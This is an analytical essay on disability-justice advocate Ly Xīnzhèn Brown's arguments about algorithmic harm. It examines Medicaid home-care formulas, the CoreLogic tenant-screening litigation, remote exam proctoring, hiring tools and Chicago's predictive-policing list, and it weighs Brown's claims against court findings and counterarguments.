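# Lydia X. Z. Brown (now Ly Xīnzhèn M. Zhǎngsūn Brown) on whose risks count in AI governance

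## Brown's work and what disability justice means

Ly Xīnzhèn M. Zhǎngsūn Brown is an American attorney, community organizer and teacher who works on disability and technology. Their central claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is that anyone judging the risks of an algorithmic system should give priority to the people with the most to lose from it. In *Disability Justice and Tech*, an interview with the Social Science Research Council, Brown (2022) mentioned software used to help decide who gets a credit card, an apartment, a job or release on bail. Such programs use information about a person to produce an assessment or a prediction, and somebody with power over that person then acts on it.

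"Count first" summarizes several of Brown's arguments, but Brown's closest wording is narrower. It comes from *Disability Discrimination and Automated Surveillance Technologies*, a 2022 podcast by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Brown's colleague Ridhi Shetty said on the podcast that government agencies should hear from the public before they adopt a surveillance tool. Brown added that the input should come specifically from "the communities that have the most to lose". Brown was talking about whom to consult. The wider claim, about whose losses should weigh most, is an interpretation of Brown's work as a whole, though a fair one.

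Brown came to AI from disability law. As a fellow at the Bazelon Center for Mental Health Law, they worked for Maryland students with disabilities who faced disproportionate discipline, restraint and seclusion. In October 2019 Georgetown hired them to co-lead a project on algorithmic fairness and disability rights at its Institute for Tech Law & Policy. The institute's announcement, *Justice Catalyst Fellow Lydia X. Z. Brown Joins Institute Project*, listed employment and public benefits among the project's subjects. Brown then moved to the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that works on technology policy, and later became director of public policy at the National Disability Institute, which promotes economic opportunity for disabled people.

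It is unclear whether Brown still holds that last post. The National Disability Institute and Georgetown University's *Ly Xīnzhèn Zhǎngsūn Brown* both list it as current, but neither page is dated. The speaker biography in the University of Washington's *What Does Law Mean in Crisis?* (2026), the notice for a lecture Brown gave in Seattle on 21 May 2026, does not mention the institute. It lists Brown as an assistant teaching professor of disability studies at Georgetown and head of the Autistic People of Color Fund, which they founded. Brown did their AI work of 2019 to 2022 under the name Lydia X. Z. Brown. Their *2023 Update*, a notice on their old blog, uses their current name.

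### Disability rights and disability justice

Brown says too many people treat "disability rights" and "disability justice" as the same thing. Disability rights means using law and policy to change conditions for disabled people. Disability justice is a movement to transform how society values disabled people, and the people most affected by overlapping forms of oppression are supposed to lead it.

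If a blind applicant cannot use a job-application website, a disability rights lawyer can sue the employer, and if the suit succeeds, the site will work with a screen reader. Brown thinks this kind of work is necessary but insufficient. In *Digital Access is Vital*, a 2021 interview with Next Century Cities, a nonprofit that promotes broadband access, they called for better enforcement of existing accessibility laws. As a student at Georgetown, they had helped win a university fund for sign-language interpretation and captioning. But an applicant who can use the site may still face an employer who does not want to hire them. Brown would also ask whether the thing being made accessible has a just purpose, which no accessibility standard covers.

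*Nothing About Us Without Us*, an essay on disability justice and AI, traces the movement to 2005 and the Disability Justice Collective, whose members included Patty Berne, Mia Mingus, Stacey Milbern, Leroy F. Moore Jr. and Eli Clare. They organized under Sins Invalid, a performance art organization. According to the essay, they had felt shut out of a disability rights movement that concentrated on straight white men with physical disabilities. Sins Invalid defines disability more broadly, to include physical impairments, sensory minorities, emotional disabilities, cognitive challenges and severe or chronic illness. Many people who fit this definition have no diagnosis, and some would not call themselves disabled, which makes them hard to count.

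"Multiply marginalized" means disadvantaged on several grounds, such as disability, race, class and gender. The phrase draws on intersectionality, a term from the legal scholar Kimberlé Williams Crenshaw. She used it to explain how the law failed Black women by recognizing sexism or racism but not the discrimination that came from the two together. Brown applies the idea to disability. They told Next Century Cities that ableism affects disabled people very differently depending on their class, caste, gender, sexuality and many other factors.

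A hypothetical example shows what this adds. An employer's screening program starts every applicant at 100 points and rejects anyone below 75. It takes off 15 points for a gap of a year or more in employment, and another 15 for a degree from a college outside a list of well-known ones. The program doesn't record disability or class, but each deduction acts as a proxy, or stand-in, for one of them, because illness often causes the gap and family income often decides the college. Suppose 100 applicants have a gap, and 80 of them went to listed colleges. Those 80 score 85 and pass, while the other 20 score 70 and fail. An auditor who looks only at applicants with gaps finds that four in five pass, and may find much the same among applicants from unlisted colleges, even though everyone the program rejected had both a gap and a degree from an unlisted college.

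### From a norm to a score

Brown traces such outcomes to ableism, a system of values that ranks people by how closely their bodies and minds match a presumed norm. On the CSIS podcast, they said these values appear in ideas such as what makes a successful student, a productive employee, or a person who poses no threat.

A harmful decision is only a few steps from there. A school has an idea of how a normal student behaves, and a vendor turns that idea into things software can measure. The software compares each student with this standard and treats deviation from it as grounds for suspicion. A disabled student must either disclose their disability in advance, with no guarantee of accommodation, or prove afterwards that they did nothing wrong.

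One of Brown's examples is the aggression-detecting microphone, which some American schools use to catch violence early. A ProPublica investigation had found that the devices flagged slamming locker doors and loud laughter. Brown pointed out that a student with cerebral palsy or a hearing impairment may speak more loudly than others, and that a student with limited dexterity may have to slam a door to shut it. The microphones can therefore single out disabled students even if nobody intends to harm them.

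The same values can also enter through the data. In *Ableism And Disability Discrimination in New Surveillance Technologies*, Brown, Shetty and colleagues (2022) argue that a program trained on the results of past ableist decisions will reproduce them. In *Disability Concerns for Our Collective Futures*, Shew (2024) observes that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, draw on existing writing about disabled people. Shew, who studies disability and technology at Virginia Tech, describes that writing as ableist and the work of non-disabled authors.

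These mechanisms call for different remedies. Better data can help a model trained on prejudiced records. The microphone is a mixed case, since a better classifier might learn to tell a loud voice from an angry one. A tool that scores job applicants for impulsiveness is a clearer example of Brown's point, because even a perfectly accurate score could penalize an applicant with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) for a trait that has no bearing on the job.

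Brown goes further, and told the Social Science Research Council that disabled people fall outside the norm "by definition", which would mean that no amount of care in the design could bring them inside it. That seems too strong, because whether someone falls outside depends on what the program measures. A test of whether a programmer's code runs, for example, doesn't measure posture or tone of voice. The claim is most convincing where an institution measures manner (gaze, voice, attendance) as a substitute for the result it cares about. The tools Brown discusses most are of this kind.

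In the Seattle lecture, Brown called ableism "a system that is about power relations" (Curry, 2026). According to Curry, who covered the lecture for the *Northwest Asian Weekly*, Brown also tied ableism closely to eugenics, which they said includes technology companies' efforts to infer from people's online behavior whether they are depressed, anxious or disabled. "Eugenics" is a strong word for research that might also steer people toward help, but Curry mostly paraphrases, and Brown may have explained their reasoning more fully in the lecture. Their worry is easier to share when an employer or insurer obtains these inferences.

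### The 2022 surveillance report

CDT published the surveillance report in May 2022. It has four authors, Brown, Ridhi Shetty, Matthew U. Scherer and Andrew Crawford, and its findings belong to all of them. They took up four areas:

- education, where they looked at remote exam proctoring and the monitoring of students;
- the criminal legal system, including predictive policing, risk scores and the use of criminal records to screen tenants;
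- health care, from medical devices that track whether patients comply with treatment to programs that predict mental illness;
- work, meaning software that manages and watches employees, and employers' wellness programs.

Brown and colleagues did not include a chapter on method, but the text and notes show how they worked. They analyzed statutes and lawsuits, such as a complaint by three disabled law graduates against the State Bar of California. They also drew on newspaper investigations and published studies, including government tests of face recognition. Six people told them their own stories, two under pseudonyms.

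Evidence of this kind is useful for showing how harm happens. One law school applicant describes a remote proctor who refused the breaks that the applicant's accommodations allowed, which shows that such refusals can happen and how. But accounts from six volunteers can't establish how common they are among disabled test-takers.

The paper does cite some rates from other people's work. In one New Mexico school district, disabled students were 18% of enrollment but the subjects of 56% of a year's threat assessments, in which school staff judge whether a student may turn violent. This is little evidence about software, because the figure doesn't separate a program's effect from what teachers and administrators were already doing. The paper also cites a Virginia study that found no racial disparity in how schools disciplined students after such assessments. That result fits poorly with the paper's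 argument, and the paper describes it as holding "at a superficial level".

Better numbers are hard to get. Shetty explained on the podcast that many people hide a disability for fear of stigma, or have never had access to a diagnosis. Brown added that marginalized people have good reason to withhold their data, since those who collect it at scale do not always have benign purposes. I think both are right, but this makes the argument harder to support, because researchers know least about the groups that Brown considers most at risk, and the distrust that Brown defends helps keep researchers from learning more.

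### Harm, participation and repair

Three of Brown's arguments are relevant to how governments and companies should handle AI. They concern who is harmed, who must take part in decisions, and why technical fixes can fail to address the main problem.

Brown holds that algorithmic discrimination falls hardest on multiply marginalized people. The term means the unjustified worse treatment of a group that results from an automated or data-driven decision system. Brown's claim is empirical and can be checked in areas such as home-care benefits and tenant screening. Brown has since applied it more widely. Curry reports that in the Seattle lecture Brown included the choice of where to build an AI data center among the decisions that can burden a community others see as "less than".

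Brown wants participation to mean more than a chance to send in comments. They told the Social Science Research Council that they want to know who leads and designs the research, and whether it answers needs that the affected communities have stated themselves. They also said that those who hold money and power must give some of it up. Consultation makes sense if disabled people know things that designers do not, but the case for transferring power also depends on the premise that designers who learned those things would still fail to act on them.

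Brown said on the CSIS podcast that a tool's accuracy "doesn't necessarily correlate to its morality". If face recognition gets better at identifying people of color, police can also use it to identify peaceful protesters more reliably. Brown had raised a similar question in April 2021, when they convened the panel behind *Disability Justice & Crip Technoscience* (2021) for the Autistic Women & Nonbinary Network. The panel asked where "algorithmic fairness" falls short as an answer to racism and ableism.

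Brown criticizes what is often called technosolutionism, the treatment of a social or political problem as one that better technology can solve. They do not use the word in the 2021 and 2022 interviews, but speak of "the wrong questions", such as whether a technology that serves prisons and policing is fair to disabled people. Brown is an abolitionist who wants to end the carceral state rather than make it fairer. CDT's position was milder. Shetty said on the podcast that the organization supported a ban on automated proctoring, but only a moratorium on police face recognition until strong protections exist. Someone could agree with Brown that accuracy does not make a use of technology just and still side with Shetty on police face recognition, if they believe that rules could control the abuses.

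## Home-care and housing algorithms: who is harmed and who is consulted

Home care is a good test of Brown's claim about who gets hurt, because the losses can be measured in hours and dollars and disabled people have sued states over them. For *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020), a CDT report, Brown, Michelle Richardson, Ridhi Shetty, Andrew Crawford and Timothy Hoagland reviewed ten years of these lawsuits and interviewed lawyers and plaintiffs. Most of the cases concern Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. It can pay for help with eating, dressing and moving about, so that a disabled person can live at home instead of in an institution.

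### From an assessment to a number of hours

Bradley Ledgerwood, an alderman in Cash, Arkansas, has cerebral palsy, and his parents look after him. The state used to pay for 56 hours of their care a week, based on a nurse's assessment. After it adopted an algorithm, it paid for only 32, although his condition had not changed. The family began to consider a nursing home, which Ledgerwood told *The Washington Post* "would destroy my life."

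A nurse used to set each person's hours of care at their own discretion. Under the new system, an assessor filled in a standard questionnaire, and a program used the answers to put the person in a Resource Utilization Group, a class of people with similar abilities who supposedly need the same amount of care. The group determined the hours. An answer affected someone's hours only if it moved them into a different group, and needs that the questionnaire left out had no effect.

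Brown and colleagues put the average cut in Arkansas at 43%, but their example, a drop from 8 hours of care a day to 5.5, is a cut of only 31%. Ledgerwood's loss does come to 43%. They cite the opinion in his lawsuit for the average, so it may describe the people who sued and not everyone in the program.

From 2011, recipients in Idaho went to an assessment center, where an assessor scored how much help they needed with tasks such as feeding, toileting and dressing. The assessor entered the scores into a "budget tool", which calculated the person's annual budget. Managers could raise that budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, a phrase the state never defined.

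Larkin Seiler, who has cerebral palsy and works for an engineering firm, saw his annual budget fall from $52,000 in 2007 to $28,000 by 2012. Idaho didn't start using the tool until 2011, so part of the fall may have had other causes. But the tool was badly built and maintained. Idaho based the formula on only 733 of its 3,512 participant records, about a fifth, because it considered only those complete and reliable. Assessors copied answers by hand from some 17 pages onto worksheets, and the judge saw a high likelihood of error. Officials knew they had to recalculate the formula every year to keep up with costs, but they didn't, and they didn't check whether the budgets met people's needs.

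Recipients had little chance of catching any of this. The state refused to share the Excel spreadsheet that contained the formula. It also fought to keep the assessment booklet secret, arguing that a private company owned the copyright and would lose money if people copied the booklet and learned to adjust their answers.

### What the courts required

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients its reasons and a hearing before it ends their benefits. Courts apply the same rule to cuts. The Idaho case became a class action for more than 4,000 people. According to Brown and colleagues, the judge found the budget tool so unreliable that its results were arbitrary, which violated the constitutional right to due process. He ordered Idaho to tell people why their budgets had fallen, what scores the assessor had given them and what the assessor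 had observed, but the state did not have to mention the tool in its notices. People could also see any parts of the booklet they needed for an appeal. Because many could not manage an appeal alone, the state had to make sure that each had a suitable representative.

A federal judge in Arkansas required notices to refer to the algorithm and to the assessment answers behind a cut, though the state did not have to explain in general how the algorithm worked. Ledgerwood's own case, in the state courts, was decided on simpler grounds. Arkansas agencies must publish proposed rules for public comment, and the department's proposal had not mentioned that an algorithm would replace the nurse's discretion. The courts stopped the state from using the tool, and thousands of people kept their benefits.

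These rulings protect people from secrecy and carelessness more than from cuts. A state can explain a reduction clearly and still leave someone without enough care. In West Virginia, a judge objected that the state had kept the factors in its formula secret, but expressly did not fault the substance of the benefit decisions.

A different legal claim, based on *Olmstead* (1999), comes closest to Ledgerwood's fear. The Supreme Court held in that case that keeping disabled people in institutions without justification is discrimination, so a cut that forces someone into a nursing home may be illegal however well the state explains it. When Brown and colleagues wrote, that claim was on hold in Idaho and had failed in Florida because none of the plaintiffs had yet lost any benefits.

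States usually defend these tools as more consistent and efficient than individual assessors. This defense has some merit. When nurses decide, two people with the same needs can get different hours, and neither can easily show why. A published formula would treat them alike and give their lawyers something specific to challenge.

But Idaho's formula was consistent only in that the same entries produced the same sum. In Oregon, plaintiffs said the state's formula had cut services for people whose needs had stayed the same or grown. Gules-Guctas analyzed 71 court dockets in *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?* and traced wrong outcomes to faults in how legal requirements are turned into code. Such a fault can affect everyone in a program, not just the people assessed by one careless nurse.

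Sometimes the purpose of automation may be to cut benefits. Brown and colleagues point to Indiana, where the welfare agency presented automation as a way to fight fraud and waste, while the governor said he wanted far fewer people on welfare. A better formula would not help much there, because the state could apply it consistently and still distribute too little money.

This evidence partly supports Brown's claim that multiply marginalized people are harmed most. Medicaid recipients in these programs are disabled and mostly poor, so the cuts affect people who are disadvantaged in two ways. There is little evidence on race and gender. Ledgerwood is white, and the 2020 report does not compare cuts between groups.

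### Mikhail Arroyo's application

Race matters more in the housing case. Mikhail Arroyo, a Latino man, suffered a brain injury in July 2015 that left him unable to walk or talk. By April 2016 he was ready to leave his nursing home. His mother and court-appointed conservator, Carmen, wanted to move with him into a two-bedroom apartment in her building in Windham, Connecticut. The building's manager, WinnResidential, checked his name with CrimSAFE, a screening program sold by CoreLogic, and turned him down. In their 2022 surveillance report, written while the lawsuit was still pending, Brown and colleagues cited reporting by The Markup (2020) and wrote that Mikhail spent a year in an institution because of the refusal.

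They also wrote that CoreLogic "automatically denied" the request. The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2023), found that it did not. CoreLogic sorts criminal records into 36 kinds of offense, and for each kind the landlord enters how many years back the program should look, up to 99 for a conviction and seven for a charge that has not led to one. If a record falls within the landlord's settings, the report comes back marked "Record(s) Found".

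WinnResidential had set the program to pick up charges like Mikhail's and had blocked its on-site staff from seeing the details, because it feared that their leasing commissions would influence their decisions. So the property manager knew only that a record existed. The report included instructions to verify that the record applied and to follow company policy, but she simply told Carmen Arroyo that the answer was no. WinnResidential executives could open the full record, yet the company later told a state commission that it did not know the facts behind such findings and trusted CoreLogic's results.

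The record was a shoplifting charge from an arrest in Pennsylvania about a year before the accident, and it was still pending when CrimSAFE found it. Carmen Arroyo learned what the record was only in December 2016, after eight months of asking, and got the charge withdrawn by April 2017. Meanwhile, she had filed a discrimination complaint against WinnResidential. The company accepted Mikhail ten days after a hearing in June 2017, and later agreed to pay $50,000 and train its staff.

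The suit against CoreLogic went worse. The trial court dismissed the disability claims in 2020. After a ten-day trial, it also rejected the race and national-origin discrimination claims because the landlord, not CoreLogic, had made the housing decision. Mikhail won only under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives people a right to see their own file. For several months, CoreLogic had told his mother that she needed a power of attorney to see his file, but he lacked the capacity to grant one. The judge awarded him $1,000 plus punitive damages.

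He lost even that award on 20 February 2026, when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed it in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026) because Carmen Arroyo had never sent a conservatorship certificate with a visible court seal, even after CoreLogic told her that one would do. The U.S. Department of Justice had sided with the Arroyos on discrimination and asked the court, in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, to set aside the judgment on that claim, but the court upheld it. The court held that a company is liable under the Fair Housing Act only if the denial of housing follows directly from what the company did, and that here WinnResidential's own choices came between CoreLogic's actions and the denial.

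They did reject the idea that a screening company can never be liable under the Act. A vendor whose product itself made the decision would be easier to sue. With a product like CrimSAFE, suing the landlord is the better option, and Mikhail got his home through the complaint against the landlord.

### An arrest record as a proxy

Neither court decided whether screening people for arrests is discriminatory, since both stopped at the question of who had caused the denial. The argument that it is discriminatory is that an arrest record shows what the police did, which may not reflect what the person did. If officers stop and arrest members of one group more often, more of them will have a record, including some who did nothing wrong. A landlord who rejects everyone with a record will then reject more of that group, even without asking about race.

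Lawyers at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had made this argument about Black and Hispanic applicants three weeks before Mikhail's rejection. They warned in guidance that a landlord could not justify excluding people for arrests alone. CoreLogic sent the guidance to its customers, and a WinnResidential vice president confirmed receiving it.

Brown and colleagues extend the argument to disability. They cite research that found disabled people almost 44% more likely to be arrested than nondisabled people. If 20 of every 100 nondisabled applicants had an arrest record, about 29 of every 100 disabled applicants would, and a blanket ban on applicants with arrest records would turn away about nine more of them. The gap exists partly because officers may mistake the gait of someone with cerebral palsy for drunkenness, or think a deaf person is defying an order they didn't hear.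 A disabled person of color can face suspicion because of both race and disability, and a landlord can't tell from the record whether either contributed to the arrest.

Mikhail's record is a poor example of the disability half of this, because he was arrested before the accident that disabled him. His disability made the refusal more harmful, because the alternative was a nursing home, and less sensible, because he was in no condition to shoplift. By the time of the appeal, the race claim was about criminal records and the disability claims were only about the paperwork for his file. No court considered whether arrest screening shuts out disabled people of color in particular, which is the question Brown would ask.

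CoreLogic can fairly say that its filter helps some applicants. In one comparison, an unfiltered search found criminal records for 14% of applicants, while CrimSAFE reported records for only 6% of the same group because landlords had set it to ignore the rest. Brown and colleagues want landlords to stop using arrest records, which would have helped Mikhail too. They go too far in saying that landlords may legally consider only convictions. HUD warned against policies that exclude people for arrests, and federal law lets companies report charges less than seven years old, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit noted.

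### Who gets asked, and who can refuse

When landlords asked CoreLogic's staff what to enter in the settings, the staff told them what other landlords had chosen. Tenants do not appear in the trial court's account of this process.

Brown would start with the tenants, who have the most to lose from a landlord's algorithm settings, just as home-care recipients have the most to lose from a state's formula. Brown's questions about who leads research, who it is accountable to and what it is for apply to both housing and home care, as does Brown's demand that the powerful give something up.

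Idaho offers the best evidence in the benefits cases for Brown's view that consultation without power is not enough. Someone who depends on home care knows things that a designer may miss, such as how much their needs vary from day to day. But Idaho's officials already knew that their formula needed recalculating every year, and they left it unchanged. More information would not have fixed that, because somebody had to be able to make them act.

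How much power people have depends on how they participate. Public comment lets them object to a proposal, but the agency still decides. In co-design, they help choose the questions on the assessment form and the hours of care assigned to each group before there is a proposal. A power to refuse would let them stop a system altogether, even one they had helped design.

Disabled people in Arkansas were consulted only through public comment, but they achieved a good deal with it. Four days after the courts barred the algorithm, the state issued an emergency rule to keep using it. A judge blocked the rule and imposed sanctions for contempt. The state then followed the proper procedure and, under public pressure, overhauled the tool and described the algorithm more clearly. After more pressure, the legislature made the agency drop the system. Brown and colleagues credit public pressure for both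 changes, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the lawsuits.

The legislature had the power to refuse, and disabled people had to persuade it. The replacement still sorts recipients into tiers, partly by algorithm, and Brown and colleagues call it "still problematic". Idaho came closer to co-design, but only because people sued. At the time of the 2020 report, the two sides were working on a new system.

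Brown and their co-authors accepted in that report that some uses might be too dangerous for any regulation to fix, and suggested that advocates might try to prevent their adoption. *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), a later report by the Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, similarly advised against using AI where it does not suit the situation, and called for whoever oversees a system to have "actual power to intercede". This would give the overseer a power to refuse, but not the people whose benefits are at stake.

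Giving recipients a veto over the method of assessment is more reasonable than giving them one over the size of the budget, which would be hard to defend because taxpayers and people still waiting for care also have a stake in it. If recipients can show that a questionnaire misses needs the program exists to meet, the state loses little by going back to nurses until it has a better one.

Consultation can easily be token if the people consulted have no veto. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an agency can correct its procedure without changing the program. They see some protection in the written record, since people who later sue can use the comments to argue that the agency acted arbitrarily, but this helps only those who can find a lawyer.

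Disabled people also disagree with one another. Some will prefer a nurse who knows them, and others will prefer a formula, perhaps because a nurse once refused to believe them. Ledgerwood wanted the state to keep paying his parents, while Seiler relied on his wife for support that the 2020 report says paid workers should have provided. An agency can use Brown's phrase about who has the most to lose to decide whom to hear first, but not to decide what to do when those people want different things.

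Brown's own project partly met their standard. Ledgerwood and his father took part in the symposium behind the 2020 report, and the organizers wanted directly affected people to lead in setting priorities. But most of the listed participants were lawyers, researchers and other professionals, and a Washington nonprofit ran the project with Ford Foundation money.

The hardest objection is that Brown defends people who keep their information from institutions they distrust, yet Idaho's formula failed partly because it rested on so few usable records. Brown and colleagues tell states to build their tools on large, representative data sets, which would require more people to hand over more information. People who need home care can hardly withhold anything anyway, because they must answer questions about toileting or go without help. In the 2022 report, Brown and colleagues call such choices "no-win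 situations". A state could make them less bad by letting recipients help decide what the form asks and what else officials may do with the answers. It would have to do so before collecting the data, much earlier than agencies usually ask for comments.

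## Exam proctoring, hiring tools and predictive policing: why accuracy is not enough

Schools and licensing bodies use exam-proctoring software to catch cheating. The software flags unusual behavior, so it can flag some disabled people because they sit, look or move differently from other test-takers.

### Exams on camera

The software runs on the student's own computer. In their 2022 surveillance report, Brown and colleagues say it can record through the webcam and microphone, log keystrokes, track the mouse and monitor the screen. It may flag a student who talks, looks away, leaves the chair or opens another program, and the school may then investigate. Some companies instead employ people to watch through the camera.

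Many disabilities produce these behaviors. A student with a bowel condition may need long or unscheduled bathroom breaks. A blind student needs a screen reader. A student who can't type may have to dictate, which means talking throughout the exam. Someone with ADHD may need scratch paper, which takes their eyes off the screen.

High overall accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose 1,000 students take an exam, nobody cheats, and 50 of them have a disability that affects their gaze or their need for breaks. The software wrongly flags 2% of the other 950, which is 19 students, and 40% of the 50, which is 20. It is correct for 96% of the students, yet the disabled students, who are 5% of the class, make up just over half of those flagged.

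Courtney Bergan, who has low vision and post-traumatic stress disorder, took the law school admission test through a company called ProctorU. Bergan's accommodations included breaks to eat, take medication and use the restroom, but the remote proctor refused the breaks and told Bergan to stay in view of the camera. By the last section, Bergan needed the restroom so badly that they were "just clicking through answers". They also have a condition that causes uncontrolled eye movements, and suspect it will get them flagged on the bar exam.

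Kiana Caton had a different problem with her state's bar exam. Face recognition has a record of misidentifying Black women like her, so she planned to keep a light shining on her face for both days of the exam, even though it sometimes gave her a headache. She had learned to do this from other law graduates with dark skin.

Better face recognition would let Caton turn off the lamp, and the technology has been improving. Brown and colleagues cite tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory. In 2019 it found that 189 algorithms were least accurate on women of color. By 2022 it had found significant improvement, though it did not test whether accuracy varied with disability.

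Greater accuracy would help Bergan less. A person refused the breaks, and the remedy was to honor accommodations that Bergan already had. A program could detect every eye movement correctly and still flag it, because the program is supposed to catch wandering eyes. To prevent those flags from counting against Bergan, the examiners would have to stop treating gaze as evidence.

CDT wanted to ban automated proctoring, but a ban would not help disabled people who need to take exams at home if schools responded by ending remote exams. The three disabled graduates who sued the State Bar of California in 2020, for example, wanted to take the exam at home because the pandemic made a test center dangerous for them. They offered to film their workspace with a second device and to scan the bathroom with a webcam before using it. The bar refused and told them to come in person.

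### Hiring tests and the limits of audits

Hiring tools also compare applicants with a norm. Brown told the Social Science Research Council that résumé-screening software may favor an Ivy League degree or words associated with leadership, which counts against people who never had those opportunities. Other tools analyze recorded interviews or try to measure an applicant's creativity or willingness to take risks.

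The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Algorithm-driven Hiring Tools* (2020) asked whether these tools amount to "expedited disability discrimination". Brown summarized the report for California's Fair Employment & Housing Council in *Statement of Lydia X. Z. Brown* (2021). Video-analysis programs rest on the assumption that successful employees make similar amounts of eye contact and speak in similar tones. Many autistic and blind people do not make typical eye contact, and depression can flatten a person's voice. Another tool is a game that supposedly measures risk-taking by having applicants inflate a balloon with the spacebar. An applicant with arthritis may stop early because it hurts, and the program may classify this as caution.

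The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) already forbids tests that tend to screen out disabled people, unless the employer can show that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. It is hard to find out which tests tend to screen disabled people out. Auditors usually compare the pass rates of different groups, but Brown told the council that there are too many kinds of disability for this to work, and that people with the same disability differ widely.

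A bill introduced in California would have protected employers who passed such an audit, and the audit would have counted only groups that made up at least 2% of applicants. Most disabled workers have conditions rarer than that. At a company with 500 applicants, a group would need ten members to count. If four applicants had Tourette's syndrome, the company could reject all of them and still pass.

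Speaking for CDT, Brown proposed that employers study a tool's design before using it and look for every way it could screen out a disabled applicant. For each one, the employer would have to offer an accommodation, change the tool or provide another way to apply. The law would prohibit the tool only if none of these worked. CDT's later work on hiring also favored repairing tools. *Screened Out* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2024) recommended steps to make digitized tests accessible and reduce their bias.

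### When better accuracy does harm

Brown's hiring rule would catch a tool that judges disabled people wrongly, but it could miss one that works well and serves a bad purpose. On the CSIS podcast, Brown said they had unlocked another Asian person's phone with their own face, and blamed training data that favored white faces. Phone owners would welcome a fix, but Brown also pointed out that the same improvement helps police identify peaceful protesters.

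Schools face a similar problem when they monitor what students write online. In a CDT survey, 81% of teachers said their school used monitoring software, and 43% of those said the school used it for discipline. Some programs search for fixed keywords, so a student who writes "I bombed that biochem exam" may come under suspicion. A current language model would probably not make that mistake. But Shetty warned that monitoring can also out transgender students and expose searches about reproductive health. A program that interprets students' writing more accurately will do this more often.

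*Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability* (Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri, 2025), a review of 76 papers, distinguishes "fairness" critiques from "structural" ones. The first kind is that a system works worse for some groups, and the usual remedy is better data. The second is that some systems are wrong even when they are fair.

Brown makes both fairness and structural critiques. Their testimony on hiring is mostly about fairness, but their wish to end the carceral state (prisons, policing and related forms of control) and their case against technosolutionism rest on a structural critique. Measuring whether a camera recognizes every face equally well can't settle whether police should point it at a protest.

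Few people who rely on the police to investigate murders will accept Brown's conclusion. Brown's criticism of predictive policing would be more persuasive if it held up without abolitionism, and Chicago is a test of whether it does.

### Chicago's list

In 2012 the Chicago Police Department began using models to predict who would shoot someone or be shot in the next 18 months. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes how researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology calculated a score for each person from factors such as past arrests, the number of times the person had been shot, and their age at their latest arrest.

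Chicago's Strategic Subjects List gave people scores of up to 500, and the police said they paid closer attention to anyone at 250 or above. *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* (Posadas, 2017), an analysis for the civil rights organization Upturn, found that 287,404 of the 398,684 people in the data, or 72%, scored above 250. That is far too many for special attention. Age accounted for about 89% of the variation in scores, so the list mostly ranked people by how young they were.

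Brown and colleagues, citing Upturn, write that a third of the people listed had no history as perpetrators or victims of any crime. Posadas counted 126,904 people, or 32%, who had never been arrested or been a victim, and 88,592 of them scored above 250. But the Chicago Office of Inspector General later reported that everyone with a score had been arrested at least once in the preceding four years.

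The watchdog is more likely to be right, because the formula used a person's age at their latest arrest, and someone never arrested has no such age. The data Upturn analyzed may have left out some arrests. Brown and colleagues also restate "never arrested" as having no history as a perpetrator. This treats arrest as a sign of guilt, an assumption they criticize the police for making.

The list looks flawed even with the watchdog's correction. An arrest for a nonviolent misdemeanor, including some speeding offenses, was enough to give someone a score. Arrests counted even if prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted the person. Someone who had been shot but never arrested got no score, although the program was supposed to identify likely victims.

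Police used the scores to help decide whom to visit with a warning and an offer of social services. Anyone they visited could face harsher charges if arrested again. Police also began mentioning scores in arrest reports. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. One district commander estimated that 95% of people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's own data listed 16.3% as gang members.

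People on an early version of the list were no more likely to be shot than similar people not on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers may have used the list to look for suspects. Brown and colleagues call this kind of result a self-fulfilling prophecy.

They do not say how many people on Chicago's list were disabled, and rely on the same higher arrest rates that count against disabled tenants. Their Florida example is more direct. The sheriff's office in Pasco County kept secret lists of students it considered likely to commit crimes. Its reasons included D grades, being a victim of domestic violence, and three or four absences in a quarter, which a chronically ill student could easily have.

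The inspector general recommended that any future program use cleaner data, provide training, limit who could see the scores, and treat arrests differently from convictions. Brown and colleagues want police to stop using discriminatory tools of this kind, whether the tools score people or places. By the end of 2021, Oakland, Santa Cruz, New Orleans and Bellingham, Washington, had banned predictive policing.

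Chicago shut down its models in November 2019, but the visits and the threat of harsher charges continued. This supports Brown's view that the institution is the deeper problem. It also means banning an algorithm may change less than its opponents hope.

The best evidence on the other side comes from focused deterrence, in which police identify the people at highest risk, warn them and offer help. R Street, a free-market think tank, cites a review of two dozen evaluations that found most such programs clearly reduced violence. R Street considers Chicago's list a bad version of the idea. If a good version prevents shootings, rejecting it would lead to more deaths, possibly in the heavily policed neighborhoods Brown wants to protect.

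Brown and colleagues would rather fund voluntary services led by the people affected. That might work too, but the programs in the review combined help with a warning, so their success does not show that help alone would be enough.

### Which tools to repair

The 2022 report recommends milder limits on schools than on police. It says schools should consult disabled people, commission outside audits and let families opt out of invasive monitoring. Yet it also calls automated mass surveillance systems in schools "unjustifiably intrusive and harmful in and of themselves", which sounds like a reason to abolish them. For the risk scores that courts use in bail decisions, the report asks only that defendants understand the tool and be able to challenge mistakes. These differences may reflect a compromise among the four authors, but there are also some good reasons to treat the tools differently.

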